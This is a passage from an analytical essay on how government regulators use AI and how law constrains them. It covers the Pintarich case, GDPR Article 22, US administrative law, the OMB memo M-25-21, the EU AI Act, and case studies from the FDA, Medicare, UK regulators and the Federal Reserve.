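All four authors work at national laboratories, and a Department of Energy programme for modernising regulation funded the work. They aren't selling the system, but the programme would benefit from a finding that reviews can go faster. An executive order of May 2025 also directs the NRC to finish reviews of new reactors within 18 months, which makes a 15-month estimate attractive. A more convincing test would have NRC engineers run the agents on an old application and check whether the agents found the same problems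 as the original reviewers.

The shared log would improve on informal calls and emails, because an investigator could later see who had asked what. But officials would be unlikely to read thousands of two-minute exchanges, so a fluent but false answer to a simple question could go unnoticed. The NRC can also save time without AI. By its own account, which Dave and colleagues cite, it cut staff hours for licensing decisions on operating reactors by 35% that way.

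### Whom each remedy would shut out

A fee makes filing costly again. Takáts recommends charging banks for each report and lowering the fines for cases they miss. In the earlier example, where an LLM cut the cost of a report to $5, a $7 fee would stop the bank from reporting transactions it didn't find suspicious. The NRC already charges about $318 an hour for its professional staff's time, so a reactor company that sends a bloated application pays for the extra reading. Fees are much worse for benefit appeals because they would deter the people with the least money. Refunding the fee to those who win helps only people who can afford to pay it first.

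Identity checks would stop one person from sending thousands of comments under invented names, but they would not stop thousands of real people from each submitting a letter written by a chatbot. The federal website for comments on proposed rules accepts anonymous submissions. Ending this could silence people the agency may most need to hear from, such as an employee who knows that her company's figures are wrong.

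A length limit would force a drug company to shorten its AI-written summary itself instead of leaving that work to the FDA. The limit should apply to the summary, not the underlying data, because a dangerous side effect may appear only on page 9,000. A limit would be harder on people without lawyers, who often include everything because they don't know which facts matter. An LLM could help them shorten their letters, but it might cut the wrong facts.

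Agencies can also ask for data in fixed fields instead of prose. The IRS spent $8.65 to process a paper tax return in 2024 and $0.23 to process an electronic one, according to figures that Dave and colleagues cite. Fixed fields work well for wages and drug doses, but badly for an argument about why a rule is unfair. They also exclude people who can't get online, or whose circumstances don't fit the form. A useful field for banks would be an estimate of how likely each transaction is to be laundering, because the problem Takáts describes arises partly because banks can't convey this in their reports. But a bank that fears a large fine might rate every transaction as highly suspicious.

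Machine sorting seems to be the remedy that excludes the fewest people, because anyone can still write at any length. An LLM can group comments that make the same point in different words, which the IRS's current software isn't designed to do. Its mistakes would mainly affect people who make an unusual point or write unclearly. If it wrongly grouped one comment in 1,000, that would be about 45 of the 44,821 comments on digital assets, and a court could strike down the rule if the agency missed a single significant one. IRS lawyers told GAO that they would first have to assess whether AI analysis of comments meets the legal requirements. Heavy reliance on sorting could also make AI harder to give up if the number of comments keeps growing.

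GAO itself used an LLM to find the main themes in the public's suggestions for new tax guidance. It reported five themes and noted that a different approach might have found others. The IRS received at most 105 such suggestions in any year GAO reviewed, so one person could have read them all in a day or two and checked the model's list.

GAO recommended that the IRS adopt a policy for mass comments, including those written with AI. The Treasury refused, saying its guidelines reflect long experience and are deliberately flexible. GAO replied that the IRS manual contains no specific guidance on the subject. The IRS could begin with a small test on a closed rule, in which an LLM sorts the comments and officials read a random sample from each pile. The test would show how many significant points the sorting missed, before the IRS relied on it for a new rule.

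## The law on officials who rely on AI

GAO could recommend that the IRS adopt a policy on AI-written comments, but it couldn't make the Treasury agree. Many rules on officials' use of AI are similarly weak, because only the executive can enforce them. Others are ordinary law, so a taxpayer, claimant or company can ask a court whether an agency made a lawful decision and gave adequate reasons for it.

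### A letter that nobody decided to send

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich, an Australian taxpayer, owed the tax office about A$1.157 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An official spoke to both men, then typed some details into a template. A computer used these to produce a letter, which the official didn't read before it went out. In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, "inclusive of" estimated interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time.

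The tax office later denied that it had agreed to cancel the rest, about A$318,000, and in May 2016 it cancelled only a small part of the interest. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), Pintarich argued that the office had no power to do this because it had already used its discretion and told him the result.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three appeal judges in the Federal Court of Australia ruled against Pintarich. They accepted that the natural reading of the tax office's letter was that his payment would settle everything. But they held that a decision requires both a conclusion in an official's mind and an outward act. The official had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much.

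Justice Kerr dissented. He pointed out that Australian departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions, and argued that the test should be whether the agency's act would look like a decision to an outsider. Otherwise, an agency could disown a letter because its official hadn't checked it. The majority thought such cases would be rare, which Kerr doubted. LLMs make his doubt more reasonable because, unlike a template that repeats the same few sentences, they can put a new mistake in every letter.

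The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018. A commentator for The Tax Institute (2018) complained that the debate over what counts as a decision was no practical help in running a modern tax system.

The ruling also gives agencies a bad incentive to send letters unread, because a generous letter probably binds the agency if an official has read and approved it, but may not otherwise. Parliament can fix this by statute, as it did for business names, where certain computer decisions are treated as the agency's own. Another taxpayer might also win by arguing that the letter was a contract, or a promise he had relied on, but Pintarich raised those arguments too late for the judges to consider.

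### European limits on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to face a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An agency can still automate such a decision if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests. The right doesn't extend to companies, so a drug company couldn't use it against a regulator.

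A rule limited to "solely" automated decisions seems to give agencies a reason to add an official who clicks "approve". European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this by requiring a meaningful check from someone with the authority and competence to change the result.

In a related case, decided by the EU Court of Justice in December 2023, a bank had refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave it a score predicting whether the applicant would repay. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the applicant would have had to seek an explanation from a bank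 that didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The same reasoning could apply to a benefit agency whose caseworkers follow a risk score. If they refuse 97 of every 100 claims with a high score, the score probably counts as the decision. If they refuse 60, it is much less clear that it does, and the court set no percentage. It is also less clear whether the reasoning covers scores used to choose whom to audit, because an audit takes up a taxpayer's time but may not affect her as seriously as a refused loan. Freezing a benefit payment is more likely to have a serious enough effect.

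People can enforce Article 22 of the GDPR by complaining to a data protection authority, suing or claiming damages. In February 2025, in a case about a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how an automated system actually used their data, not just a complicated formula.

The European approach protects people better than the Australian approach in Pintarich. The Australian judges held that there was no decision because no official had considered the interest charge. The EU court was willing to treat a credit score as a decision, even though a bank employee was involved afterwards.

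### The American duty to give reasons

When American courts review an agency's decision, they mostly look at its reasons. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside a final decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety, the Supreme Court said an agency must examine the relevant data and rationally connect the facts to its choice. Under an older case, *Chenery*, the court judges the reasons the agency gave when it acted, so government lawyers can't defend the decision later with new ones.

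This duty applies whether or not an official used AI. Suppose the FDA refuses a drug because Elsa's output showed liver damage in 6% of patients, when the trial found it in 2%. The company can show the court the trial report, and relying on Elsa would be a poor defence for the FDA.

The duty to give reasons is much weaker when the stated reasons are good but had little to do with the decision. An LLM might recommend refusing a permit and then write a sensible explanation that an official signs. Courts rarely examine whether such an explanation was the real reason, although in 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because it seemed contrived. Caputo warns that requiring agencies to explain AI outputs may produce explanations made up afterwards, which would show only that an agency can tell a good story. He adds that officials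 also make up explanations afterwards when they don't use AI.

The duty also rarely applies to an agency's choice of whom to inspect or audit. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners wanted the FDA to act against the unapproved use of drugs for executions, and the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's refusal to enforce. People who live near a factory that a model wrongly scores as safe would therefore struggle to challenge the score. An audited taxpayer can dispute the extra tax, but usually can't contest how a model selected her.

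The Constitution's guarantee of due process also protects people who lose benefits. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that Idaho's tool for setting Medicaid budgets was so unreliable that it violated due process. This protection is stronger than the duty to give reasons, because the judge examined whether the tool worked.

### Handing authority to outsiders

An agency generally can't delegate its decisions to an outside body without permission from Congress. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), an appeals court said an agency may take outside advice but may not rubber-stamp it. In 2025 the Supreme Court allowed the Federal Communications Commission to use a private company to run a telephone subsidy fund, partly because the commission kept the final say.

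These cases involved organisations rather than software, so it isn't settled how far they apply to an AI system. An agency that runs a company's model on its own computers could argue that the model is a tool, like a spreadsheet. The argument for treating the company as an outside decision-maker is stronger if the company chooses the factors the model uses, changes the model without telling the agency and keeps its workings secret. Even then, an official's signature may satisfy a court unless the challenger can prove that the official exercised no judgement. Evidence of how long the official spent on each file would help the challenger, but the agency holds it.

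### The White House memo on agencies' own AI

The main American rules written for agencies' own AI are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), issued on 3 April 2025. In it, Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, told agencies to adopt AI faster but set minimum practices for high-impact uses. A use can be high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a serious decision, even if a person oversees that decision.

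The memo covers AI that an agency uses to carry out enforcement. It doesn't cover rules that the agency writes about other people's AI, or the agency's investigations of AI products. For example, the memo applies if the Federal Trade Commission uses a chatbot to investigate a shop, but not if the commission investigates the chatbot itself.

Agencies must test a high-impact system before using it and write an impact assessment that covers its purpose, data and possible harms. Agencies that can't see the vendor's code can test the system by giving it questions and checking the answers. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* lists the other practices, which include monitoring, staff training, safeguards against failure, a way to appeal and a way for users to give feedback.

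Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to comply or stop using the AI. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must put the reasons in writing, report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and renew it every year. The agency must also publish a summary.

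The public summary is useful, but the chief AI officer's job includes promoting AI in the agency. An officer who has spent a year persuading staff to use a tool may be reluctant to switch it off when a required assessment is missing.

FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on its safeguards for 90 high-impact uses and withdrew four others from full use. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed both the monitoring plan and the independent review as incomplete. The State Department's inventory gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses. The deadline evidently made some agencies act, but this evidence comes mostly from the agencies themselves. When TIGTA examined IRS systems directly, it found missing assessments.

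A person harmed by a system that didn't go through these steps can't sue under the memo, which Vought says "does not create rights or obligations for the public". She might cite a missing test as evidence that a decision was arbitrary, but she would still need a separate law to challenge it under. The agencies and the budget office are responsible for enforcing the memo, and the budget office also tells agencies to use more AI. Inspectors general and GAO can expose failures but can't order an agency to stop.

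The memo, including its duty to test AI, still seems to stand under the new "super intelligence" wording. Dickey, in *AI by any other name*, says the September 2026 order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, report that the State Department's instructions also preserve legal language.

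### How human review can avoid the safeguards

Much depends on what "principal basis" means, and in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for federal agencies, interpreted it fairly generously. OPM advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the underlying record and bases the decision on it. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* reports that the use is high-impact if officials ratify the output without reviewing the record.

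This distinction is hard to apply to a tool meant to save reading. If an official has 200 applications and each takes 15 minutes to read, an independent review takes 50 hours. If she instead spends five hours reading AI summaries of them, the tool's output is a principal basis for her decisions under OPM's test. An agency's paperwork could describe the full review even though its staff read only the summaries.

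In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, says agencies have often treated AI as not high-impact if it doesn't make the decision directly. The IRS applies the high-impact label more broadly to its audit tools. OPM wrote only about hiring, but a regulator could use similar reasoning for summaries of drug trials or bank files. Before accepting that reasoning, the budget office could ask for records of how often officials opened the original files.

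### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The EU AI Act is binding law, and its list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim them. The list also includes several police uses, but not reviewing drug applications or supervising banks, so the Act's strictest duties mostly do not apply to those two uses.

According to one of the Act's recitals, which guide how courts interpret it, AI intended for tax and customs authorities' administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law enforcement AI. A model that picks tax returns for audit would probably fall outside this category, but one that profiles suspects in a criminal tax case might not. The entry on credit scoring also exempts AI used to detect financial fraud.

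The Dutch childcare benefit model shows how hard these lines can be to draw. The tax authority ran the model, which suggests an exemption, but used it to choose which benefit applications to check. A parent could argue that this was part of judging her eligibility. The authority could reply that the model only prepared the work for an official. The Act exempts some preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile people, so the parent would have a good argument.

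For systems on the list, public authorities must assign trained people to oversee them, assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, and tell people that AI is involved. Developers must design the systems so that overseers can guard against automation bias. Someone affected by a decision based on one of these systems can demand an explanation of the AI's role, which she can use in an appeal. She can also complain to the national authority that enforces the Act, but each country decides how far that authority can fine public bodies.

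These high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law that took effect that July postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list. The original Act also gave many existing systems intended for public authorities until August 2030 to comply. In the meantime, people in the EU can rely on Article 22, national administrative law and discrimination law.

### Advice on AI in enforcement

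The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, commissioned Karanicolas to study AI in enforcement. He thinks agencies lack working definitions of words such as "fair", "safe" and "explainable", and that publishing information about AI doesn't give the public power to change how agencies use it. He also doubts that risk assessments catch everything important, because they work best for harms that officials can predict and count, and less well for harm to individuals or unexpected problems.

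Karanicolas recommends that agencies publish risk assessments and plan how they would retire a failing system. He would let them withhold information only if disclosure would clearly harm enforcement and that harm outweighed the public interest. This test seems sensible. Under it, the IRS could keep its audit triggers secret but would probably have to say whether anyone had tested the model.

In December 2024, the conference recommended that agencies assess and oversee their enforcement tools, and say in notices to regulated parties when a tool provided a meaningful basis for an action. A drug company that received an AI-assisted warning letter would then know to check it for invented facts. But the recommendation is only advice, and a company can't sue an agency for ignoring it.

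### Should courts defer to audits?

Caputo's proposal would let courts enforce much of this advice. An agency that relied on AI for a rule or an individual decision would add a "Model and System Dossier" to the official record. The dossier would describe what the system does, where its data came from, how well it performs for different groups, how it fails under deliberate attack and who is responsible for it. If independent auditors verified that the agency had met set standards, courts would presume that the technical part of its decision was reasonable. Courts would be more sceptical of agencies without a proper audit.

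The agency would also have to update the dossier and notify the public when a model changed enough to affect outcomes or reasoning. If the FDA relied on Elsa for decisions, Elsa's switch from Claude to Gemini in March 2026 would likely be such a change. If the change in effect altered the rule the agency was applying, the agency would have to follow the usual process for amending a rule.

This is attractive because a judge can check whether an audit took place more easily than she can evaluate a neural network. Challengers could also use the dossier to find faults, which would give them more evidence than they usually have now.

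Good average results can hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose an audit finds that a tool is right on 98% of 50,000 benefit claims. If 200 of the 1,000 errors affect the 500 claimants with a rare illness, the tool is wrong about 40% of that group and still passes the audit. An auditor would notice only if she knew to check that illness separately. A claimant could still use her medical records to challenge the refusal of her own claim, but she would have trouble showing that the tool was faulty.

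An audit can also test the wrong thing. Robodebt's arithmetic was right, so a dossier of arithmetic checks could have led a court to defer more to the scheme. Testing it on people with irregular work would have exposed the fault, so the proposal depends heavily on who sets the standards.

Caputo admits that an agency's internal auditors may miss the same problems as the people they check. He would combine them with GAO, inspectors general and perhaps a central review office within the White House budget office. GAO has the strongest claim to independence because it works for Congress. The budget office would have a conflict of interest, as it does under M-25-21, because it would be auditing tools it had urged agencies to adopt.

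Another objection is that dossiers would add to the paperwork that already slows agencies down. Caputo replies that one audit can cover thousands of decisions, but accepts that his proposal fails if the cost of audits rises as fast as the complexity of the systems. Congress could test the proposal on a few high-impact systems before asking courts to defer. Judges would also have to decide what to do when an audit was wrong. Cancelling every affected decision could leave millions of people waiting for benefits, so Caputo would sometimes let the decisions stand while the agency fixed the fault. That may be practical for the agency, but it would be hard on people the system had wrongly refused.

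## Have regulators that use AI limited its use by others?

Several regulators use AI or statistical models themselves and have set rules for others who use them. If using AI made regulators unable to limit it, one would expect these rules to be weak or unenforced.

| Regulator | Own use | Limits on others | Binding and enforced? | Does it meet them itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Elsa, June 2025 | Draft guidance on AI evidence; human review of AI-written factory documents | Guidance isn't binding; factory rules are, and the FDA cited them in April 2026 | Promises human review, but gave no error rates when it launched Elsa 4.0 |
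| US Medicare agency | AI-assisted prior approval, January 2026 | Insurers can't deny care on an algorithm's prediction alone | Binding; the agency audits insurers | Requires a clinician for denials, but pays contractors from savings |
| UK Financial Conduct Authority | Pilot of AI website audits | General rules on customers and managers, none specific to AI | General rules are binding | The rules cover firms only |
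| UK Information Commissioner | Tool for checking cookie banners, announced January 2024 | Data protection law | Binding; order against a leisure company in 2024 | The same law covers the commissioner's office |
| EU AI Office | European Commission's staff assistant, October 2024 | Duties on makers of general-purpose AI models | Binding; power to enforce since August 2026 | The duties fall on model makers |
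| US Federal Reserve | Statistical bank ratings, 1993 | Guidance on banks' models; stress tests | Guidance isn't law, but the Fed rejected a large bank's plan in 2014 | Partly; auditors found gaps in 2016 |

### The FDA's advice to drug companies

In January 2025, five months before it launched Elsa, the FDA published *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug. Under the draft, a company first defines the question that the model will help answer and the model's exact role. It then rates the risk by how much the answer depends on the model and how bad a wrong answer would be.

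In one of the FDA's examples, a drug has a life-threatening side effect, and a company wants a model to decide which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours in hospital. Nothing else informs the decision and a mistake could kill someone, so the risk is high. In the other example, a model checks how full each vial of an injectable drug is. A wrong volume would also be serious, but the manufacturer separately measures a sample from every batch, so the risk is medium. For a high-risk model, the FDA may ask for details of its design, training data and testing.

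Elsa could get a high rating on the same scales if a reviewer relied entirely on its summary of 800 adverse event reports to decide whether a drug needs a warning. If the reviewer also read a random sample of the reports, the risk might fall to medium, as it does for the vials. A company that used a model this way would have to be ready to show the FDA how it had tested the model. When the FDA launched Elsa 4.0 in May 2026, it promised that experts verify the tool's work but gave no error rates.

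The guidance is formally a weak limit on the use of AI. It isn't binding, and it excludes drug discovery and internal work, such as drafting a submission, that doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. The FDA still listed it as a draft in July 2026. According to *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (Spontoni, 2026), the principles for AI in drug development that the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published in January 2026 are also voluntary.

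Companies may still treat the draft as stricter than it is. Tala Fakhouri, who helped write it and now works for the research contractor Parexel, told STAT's Brittany Trang that companies were reading it as conservatively as possible to avoid risk. She has some interest in calling her own guidance flexible, but her account is plausible, since a company that could lose years of work would rather do too much testing than too little.

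The FDA wrote the guidance before Elsa existed, so the agency's use of Elsa can't be why the guidance was so mild. That use might be why the FDA hadn't finished the guidance 18 months later, but no document shows this. The FDA's own use of AI grew quickly, but as of July 2026, PharmaVoice reported no change in the agency's policies on drug companies' use of AI.

In January 2026 the FDA loosened some limits on devices by easing the path to market for low-risk AI health products, according to HBW Insight's *Makary Touts ‘AI Revolution,’ Announces Guidance Docs On Wellness Products*. Marty Makary, then commissioner, championed both this change and Elsa. The agency's experience with Elsa may have made it more relaxed about AI, or Makary may just have liked AI in both places.

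The FDA's own use of AI may also encourage companies to use it, even if the rules don't change. Turow advises companies to run their submissions through AI before filing, since the agency will probably do the same.

### A factory that relied on an AI agent

The FDA's warning letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is the best evidence that the agency can still limit others' use of AI. Purolea made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, and had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records. Inspectors who visited in October 2025 found that the company had sold drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, which means showing that the process reliably produces what it should. The company replied that it hadn't known about this requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

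The FDA called this overreliance on AI. It told Purolea that if the company resumed production, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear anything an AI agent produced for this work. The FDA could require this under its existing manufacturing rules, which already made the quality unit responsible for approving such documents.

The FDA sent the letter while it was giving its own staff AI agents, so its own use of AI apparently did not deter it from criticising Purolea's. The FDA can also argue that it follows the same principle, since it says its experts check Elsa's output. But Purolea had to let inspectors see whether anyone had checked its documents, and no outside inspector routinely verifies the FDA's checks.

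Purolea was also an easy company for the FDA to act against. Inspectors found insects and filth in the building, the company hadn't tested its products for microbes, and it had already stopped production. A warning letter to a large drug company with clean factories and a well-documented AI system would be stronger evidence that the FDA is willing to limit companies' use of AI. The Purolea letter was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026), so the agency has rarely enforced such limits.

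The FDA may set more limits soon. In August 2026 its device centre published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (described in Mintz's *FDA In Flux*, 2026). The risks the centre names include authentic-looking hallucinations and poor visibility into other companies' underlying models. It is considering tests modelled on how doctors qualify, then repeated testing once a device is on sale, with clinicians checking samples of its output. It might accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for that monitoring.

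FDA staff had seen several of these problems in Elsa, which made up studies and whose underlying model changed in March 2026. The regulator could have learned from its own use, but people who follow AI already knew about these risks, and the paper came from the device centre rather than the office that runs Elsa. The link would be more convincing if the centre cited an error its own staff had found. Repeated testing and sample checks would also suit Elsa.

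### Medicare's rule for insurers and its own programme

Medicare, the US public health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, covers more than half its members through private insurers. These insurers have sometimes used algorithms to decide how much care to pay for. Since January 2024, Medicare has required them to assess each patient's circumstances and to have a doctor or other suitable clinician review any denial made on medical grounds. An insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will need nursing care after a hospital stay, but it can't stop paying based on that prediction alone.

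Two years later, the agency began using AI for similar decisions itself. Its WISeR programme started in six states in January 2026. Under it, technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments, such as knee arthroscopy for arthritis, before Medicare pays for them. Doctors can skip this step, but then a reviewer checks the claim before payment.

WISeR requires a licensed clinician to make any decision to deny payment, so Medicare has applied to itself the main protection it imposes on insurers. This suggests that an agency can keep a limit on a technology even when it wants to use that technology itself.

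The way Medicare pays the companies is more worrying, because each receives a share of what it saves Medicare. Suppose a company's share is 10% and a doctor requests a $20,000 treatment. The company earns $2,000 if its clinician refuses and nothing if she approves. Medicare can adjust payments for the quality of the reviews, but a clinician whose employer profits from refusals isn't a very independent check on the AI. Private insurers have the same conflict of interest, which is a large part of why Medicare needed to regulate them.

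Early savings can't show whether WISeR works, because a wrong refusal saves as much money as a right one. Counting successful appeals would miss patients who were wrongly refused but gave up. Having doctors with no stake in the result review a random sample of approved and refused requests would be more informative.

In late 2024 the agency also proposed stricter rules to stop insurers' AI from discriminating between patients, but it left them out of the final version in April 2025. Without internal documents, the simpler explanation is the change of president that January, because the new administration opposed many such rules. The timing also fits the worry that a regulator avoids rules it would have to follow itself, since the agency announced WISeR that June and may have been planning it earlier.

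### Two British regulators

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which tried using LLMs to audit websites, has said it doesn't plan extra rules for AI. It relies on general duties, such as a firm's duty to seek good outcomes for its customers, and on rules that hold named managers responsible. Both are binding, but a bank has to work out how they apply to its chatbot. In January 2026 a committee of MPs criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for this "wait-and-see" approach, and asked the FCA for practical guidance.

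The Information Commissioner enforces data protection law, which gives the office more specific powers over AI. In February 2024, a month after announcing its own AI tool for finding websites with unlawful cookie banners, the office ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scans to monitor staff attendance at its leisure centres. Checking cookie banners is very different from scanning employees' faces, so there was little inconsistency between the order and the office's own use of AI. In November 2024 it published audits of companies that make AI recruitment tools, with almost 300 recommendations.

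The two regulators use AI and work under the same government, but they set different limits on others' use of it. The most obvious reason is that they enforce different laws.

The DRCF's four members are also sharing skills for auditing the AI systems of the firms they regulate, through a group described in DRCF (2026). In March 2026 the group discussed using formal powers to get information from firms, and it planned sessions on testing live systems and testing with artificial data. Regulators need this kind of knowledge to set limits. But the group builds on a 2022 report on auditing algorithms, written before LLMs were common in offices, so the regulators' interest in auditing didn't begin with their own use of LLMs.

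Regulators' own use of AI could still raise expectations for companies. The law firm CMS advises companies in *How Regulator AI Use Could Affect Businesses* (2026) to treat regulators' governance and testing as a benchmark for their own. If a regulator tests its AI, a company that doesn't would find it harder to claim that testing is impractical. But if the regulator's tests were lax, the company could cite them in its defense. CMS is advising clients on what may happen, and doesn't cite a case in which a regulator used its own practice as the standard.

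### The EU's new powers

The EU AI Act requires companies that make general-purpose AI models, including the LLMs behind popular chatbots, to document their models. Makers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce these requirements. It can demand information, test a model, and seek changes to it or its withdrawal from the market. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

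A request for information is usually an early step, so the number of requests is weak evidence of whether a company changed a model as a result. A few months is also too short to judge a new enforcer, because an investigation that ends in a large fine can take years.

The European Commission gave its staff an LLM assistant, GPT@EC, in October 2024. The AI Act had entered into force that August, after more than three years of negotiation, so the assistant can't have weakened the Act's text. It could affect enforcement, for example if the AI Office used a company's model to help judge that company's documents, but general office use isn't evidence that it affects enforcement.

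The Act's weaknesses seem to have causes other than regulators' own use of AI. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act leaves much of the detail to industry standards and a voluntary code, that it divides enforcement between the AI Office and national authorities, and that governments struggle to pay for the technical expertise they need. The Act also assumes that a system stays fairly stable after release, which is a poor fit for agents that plan and adapt as they work. Gardhouse and colleagues analyse the law rather than a record of enforcement.

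### Bank supervisors and their models

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank and a supervisor of many banks, has used statistical models for much longer. In 1993 it introduced a system that used banks' financial reports to estimate what rating an examiner would give each bank, so that supervisors could spot trouble between visits. In 2011 it and another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance telling banks to test their own models before using them, keep checking them afterwards, and have each one challenged by informed people who hadn't built it.

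The Federal Reserve also runs stress tests, using its own models to estimate how much large banks would lose in a severe recession. If a bank estimates that it would lose $10 billion and the Federal Reserve's model predicts $16 billion, supervisors have reason to question the bank's figure. In 2014 the Federal Reserve rejected Citigroup's plan to pay more to shareholders, partly because it doubted the bank's ability to project losses across its global business.

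This is a good example of a regulator using models while strictly limiting others' use of them. Its own models gave it a second opinion that didn't come from the bank. It said it kept parts of those models secret partly because banks might copy them, and every bank could then miss the same danger.

The Federal Reserve did not manage its own models with all the care it expected of banks. In 2016 GAO found that it managed the risks of each stress-test model individually but paid too little attention to how the models worked together. Banks complained for years that they couldn't see the models the Federal Reserve used to assess them. Several banking groups sued in December 2024, and in October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing the models.

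The Federal Reserve's precedent applies best to regulators that build their own tools. Its economists designed its models, knew what went into them and could compare their predictions with later losses. An agency that buys an LLM may not know what data it was trained on, and if the agency uses it to summarize documents, there are no later results to check the summaries against. The agency could use AI heavily without gaining the expertise that made the Federal Reserve hard for banks to fool.

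### Other reasons for weak limits

Political direction explains much of what American regulators have done. The White House told agencies to adopt AI faster, and in early 2025 President Trump ordered them to eliminate ten regulations for each new one. BioSpace's *2025 Reshaped the FDA. What Will 2026 Hold?* reports that the order counted guidance as regulation. This gives the FDA a reason to leave its advice to drug companies in draft. The turnover of FDA commissioners in 2026 may also have delayed the final version.

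Industry pressure is harder to assess. The FDA received more than 100 comments on the draft. RAPS reports that PhRMA, the drug industry's lobby group, supported the draft's exclusion of AI that doesn't affect safety, quality or the reliability of studies, and asked the FDA to declare such AI outside its authority. The exclusion was already in the draft, so these comments can't have caused it. PhRMA also asked for clearer definitions, which could make a rule easier to enforce.

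Staff shortages probably matter almost everywhere. The FDA has lost about one in five employees, and industry speakers at a December 2025 conference said its drug centre had received more than 800 submissions involving AI, according to RAPS. Most supervisors in one of the two financial surveys said they couldn't properly assess AI tools. A regulator in this position may write vague limits because it couldn't check compliance with precise ones.

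Both political pressure and staff shortages also lead agencies to use AI themselves, which could make their own use look harmful when it isn't. Suppose half of all regulators are under political pressure to favour AI. Of these, 80% adopt it and 80% write weak limits. Among the rest, both figures are 20%. Suppose also that, within each half, adopting AI has no effect on the limits a regulator writes. Weak limits would still be much more common among adopters:

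$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$$

Only 32% of the regulators that didn't adopt AI would set weak limits. A researcher who compared the two groups without knowing about the pressure would conclude that using AI had more than doubled the chance of weak limits.

Regulators that use little AI don't seem especially strict about firms' use of it either. In the Cambridge survey, about 62 of the 130 regulators were at most exploring AI for their own work, but only 28 regulators collected data on firms' adoption of it. So at least 34 regulators that used little AI didn't report collecting this data, which is a first step towards limiting firms' use. Collecting data is only a rough sign of strictness, but the figures suggest that many regulators had weak oversight of AI before they depended on it.

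### What these cases can support

At least two of these cases are clear counterexamples to the claim that a regulator can't limit AI once it uses AI itself. The FDA enforced human review against Purolea while it was expanding Elsa, and the Federal Reserve enforced high standards for banks' projections while relying heavily on its own models.

The cases can't show how often, or by how much, a regulator's own use of AI weakens the limits it sets on others. All six regulators are large and well known, and there is no comparison group of similar regulators that don't use AI. Most of the new tools have also been in use for less than two years, which is too short for staff to lose much skill or for an agency to become unable to work without the tool. The Purolea letter shows that the FDA could set a limit in April 2026, when many of its reviewers had learned their jobs without Elsa, but it is much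 weaker evidence that the agency could do so if its reviewers had always used Elsa.

The EU could provide a better test. From December 2027, authorities in 27 countries are due to enforce the same rules on many high-risk uses of AI, but their budgets and their own use of AI will differ. Researchers could start recording now how much each authority uses AI and how many technical staff it has. They could then give every authority the same file from an imaginary company, with known faults in its AI system, and see which authorities find the faults and what they order the company to do. Repeating this every few years would show whether strictness fell more at authorities that came to rely on AI than at those that didn't.
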